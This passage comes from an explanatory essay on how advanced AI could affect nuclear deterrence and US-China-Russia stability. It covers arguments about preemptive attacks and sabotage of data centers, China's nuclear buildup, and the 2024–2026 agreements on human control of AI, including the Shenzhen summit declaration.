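A government might also attack because of what it expects AI to do in a few years. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might be tempted to attack its rivals before they built their own.

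Goldstein and Salib suggest that countries without AGI could respond by giving more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so that killing one leader would not prevent retaliation. They could also build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch. A weak state could even threaten to damage the world's climate by exploding a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could stop. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorized launch much more likely.

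They are not sure that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, partly because nuclear weapons are fairly simple and not connected to a network. But a country could adopt the dangerous countermeasures simply because it feared that AGI would defeat deterrence. That fear might last for years after the evidence suggested it was unfounded, since nobody could prove that a breakthrough had not happened.

Goldstein and Salib think that even if deterrence holds, a country with AGI might win conventional wars so easily that it would fight more of them, although it would still have reason not to invade a nuclear-armed rival. They think the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example. More such wars would mean more opportunities for the accidents described above.

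The country that is behind in AI might be the one to attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state trying to gain overwhelming superiority through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and presents it as a kind of deterrence, since a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to race ahead. It recommends building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

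The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear explosion, but it would have to stop a rival's AI before the danger appeared, based on a forecast of what the AI would be able to do. The rival might also be using the same data centers to design medicines and run businesses. If the United States is only about seven months ahead of China, as Pimpale estimates, neither government could easily tell when a normal lead was becoming decisive.

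Sabotage might also achieve little, because bombs would destroy chips but not the knowledge of how to train a model, and engineers could move the work to other sites. The United States could still respond with force to an attack on American data centers.

A government would need to be very frightened of a rival's AI before bombing its data centers made sense. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 10 percent chance that American AI would eventually destroy their deterrent, and a 20 percent chance that bombing the data centers would lead to nuclear war. Even if the bombing were certain to end the AI threat, losing the deterrent would have to be more than twice as bad as nuclear war for the attack to be worthwhile. Cyberattacks are more likely, because the attackers can hope to remain unknown, but a cyberattack could still frighten the victim if it spread to military networks.

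### Could a larger Chinese force calm a crisis?

Kristensen and colleagues suggest that China's leaders may worry less about losing their arsenal as it grows, and so be less likely to overreact. They also note that the United States and Russia have long kept silo missiles ready to launch on warning and have called this stabilizing. If the two countries are right about their own missiles, it is hard to see why keeping missiles ready to launch on warning would be uniquely dangerous in China.

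Better warning could reduce the risk of nuclear war as well. A government that might otherwise have to act on a rumor, a hacked message or the sudden silence of a base could use good satellites to see that no missiles were in the air. Better warning would also let China recognize a small launch, or one heading somewhere else, instead of assuming it was under a large attack.

How much a larger force would calm a crisis depends on which weapons China adds. If CSIS is right that almost no missile in a Chinese silo would survive an American first strike, the 320 new silos protect China mainly by absorbing American warheads or by giving it missiles to launch on warning. In a crisis, Xi would still have to decide within minutes whether to launch them. More mobile launchers would let him wait, as long as they had left their garrisons and the United States could not track them. Quieter submarines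 would help him most, because they could stay hidden at sea in peacetime and would not have to move when a crisis began.

China's nuclear buildup will reassure it less if the United States responds with better tracking or more counterforce weapons. China could then have twice as many warheads and be no more confident that enough of them would survive an attack.

### What have governments agreed?

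Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which neither country is known to want. It does not cover the software leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way or where the enemy's weapons are. The Taiwan example would be consistent with the statement, because people would have made every decision.

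According to Horowitz, the United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. He also lists France and Britain, but not Russia, among the countries that have pledged to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

Arms control helps less than it did. New START never covered China, but its end in February 2026 freed the United States to deploy more warheads, and China may build more in response. Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that American officials want China to join any replacement treaty.

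When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, but China's uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI".

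Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that the United States and China were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

War on the Rocks describes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and aim to reduce misunderstanding. They do not limit either country's AI, and neither side can verify or enforce them. The channel could help if, say, an American naval drone malfunctioned and rammed a Chinese ship. It would help less with a nuclear false alarm, because someone would have to use it within minutes, and a government that expected a surprise attack might think a reassuring message was part of the deception.

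### What did the Shenzhen summit produce?

Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for about 80 minutes. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. At the start, Trump said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three points concern United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

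Ozimek traces the sentence about nuclear war to a 1984 speech by Ronald Reagan and a 1985 American-Soviet statement, and China had already repeated it in a policy paper in late 2025. The promise of a dialogue among all three countries is more significant, because China has long resisted such talks. But the declaration gives no dates or procedures for the dialogue, as Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) points out. The declaration also sets no limits on weapons and does not mention AI.

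Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human control of military AI. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

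The dispute over Taiwan, the political dispute most likely to cause a nuclear crisis, is no closer to a solution. Xi told Trump that the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in their relationship, according to bdnews24's *Trump, Xi, Putin conclude historic meeting* (2026). Xi also repeated his call to eliminate all nuclear weapons, while China continued to build them.

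If the promised dialogue takes place, it could start with steps that don't require any country to give up warheads, such as a standing agreement to give advance notice of missile tests so that no country mistakes a test for an attack. China notified the United States, France and some other countries before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, but it did not notify Japan or the Philippines.

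Horowitz proposes that countries promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches and agree on how to handle accidents involving autonomous weapons. He models the second proposal on a Cold War agreement that set rules for encounters between the US and Soviet navies. But outsiders cannot see how much of a drone's behavior its software decides, and governments may not want to explain it.

China could make the DF-26 less dangerous by basing the missile's nuclear launchers apart from its conventional ones and telling the United States where the nuclear launchers are. American commanders could then avoid hitting them in a conventional war, but would also know where to aim in a nuclear war. China is therefore unlikely to agree unless it is confident that enough of its other nuclear weapons would survive. Horowitz expects the same problem with a pledge to keep people in control of nuclear launches,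 since the countries least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the least willing to sign.
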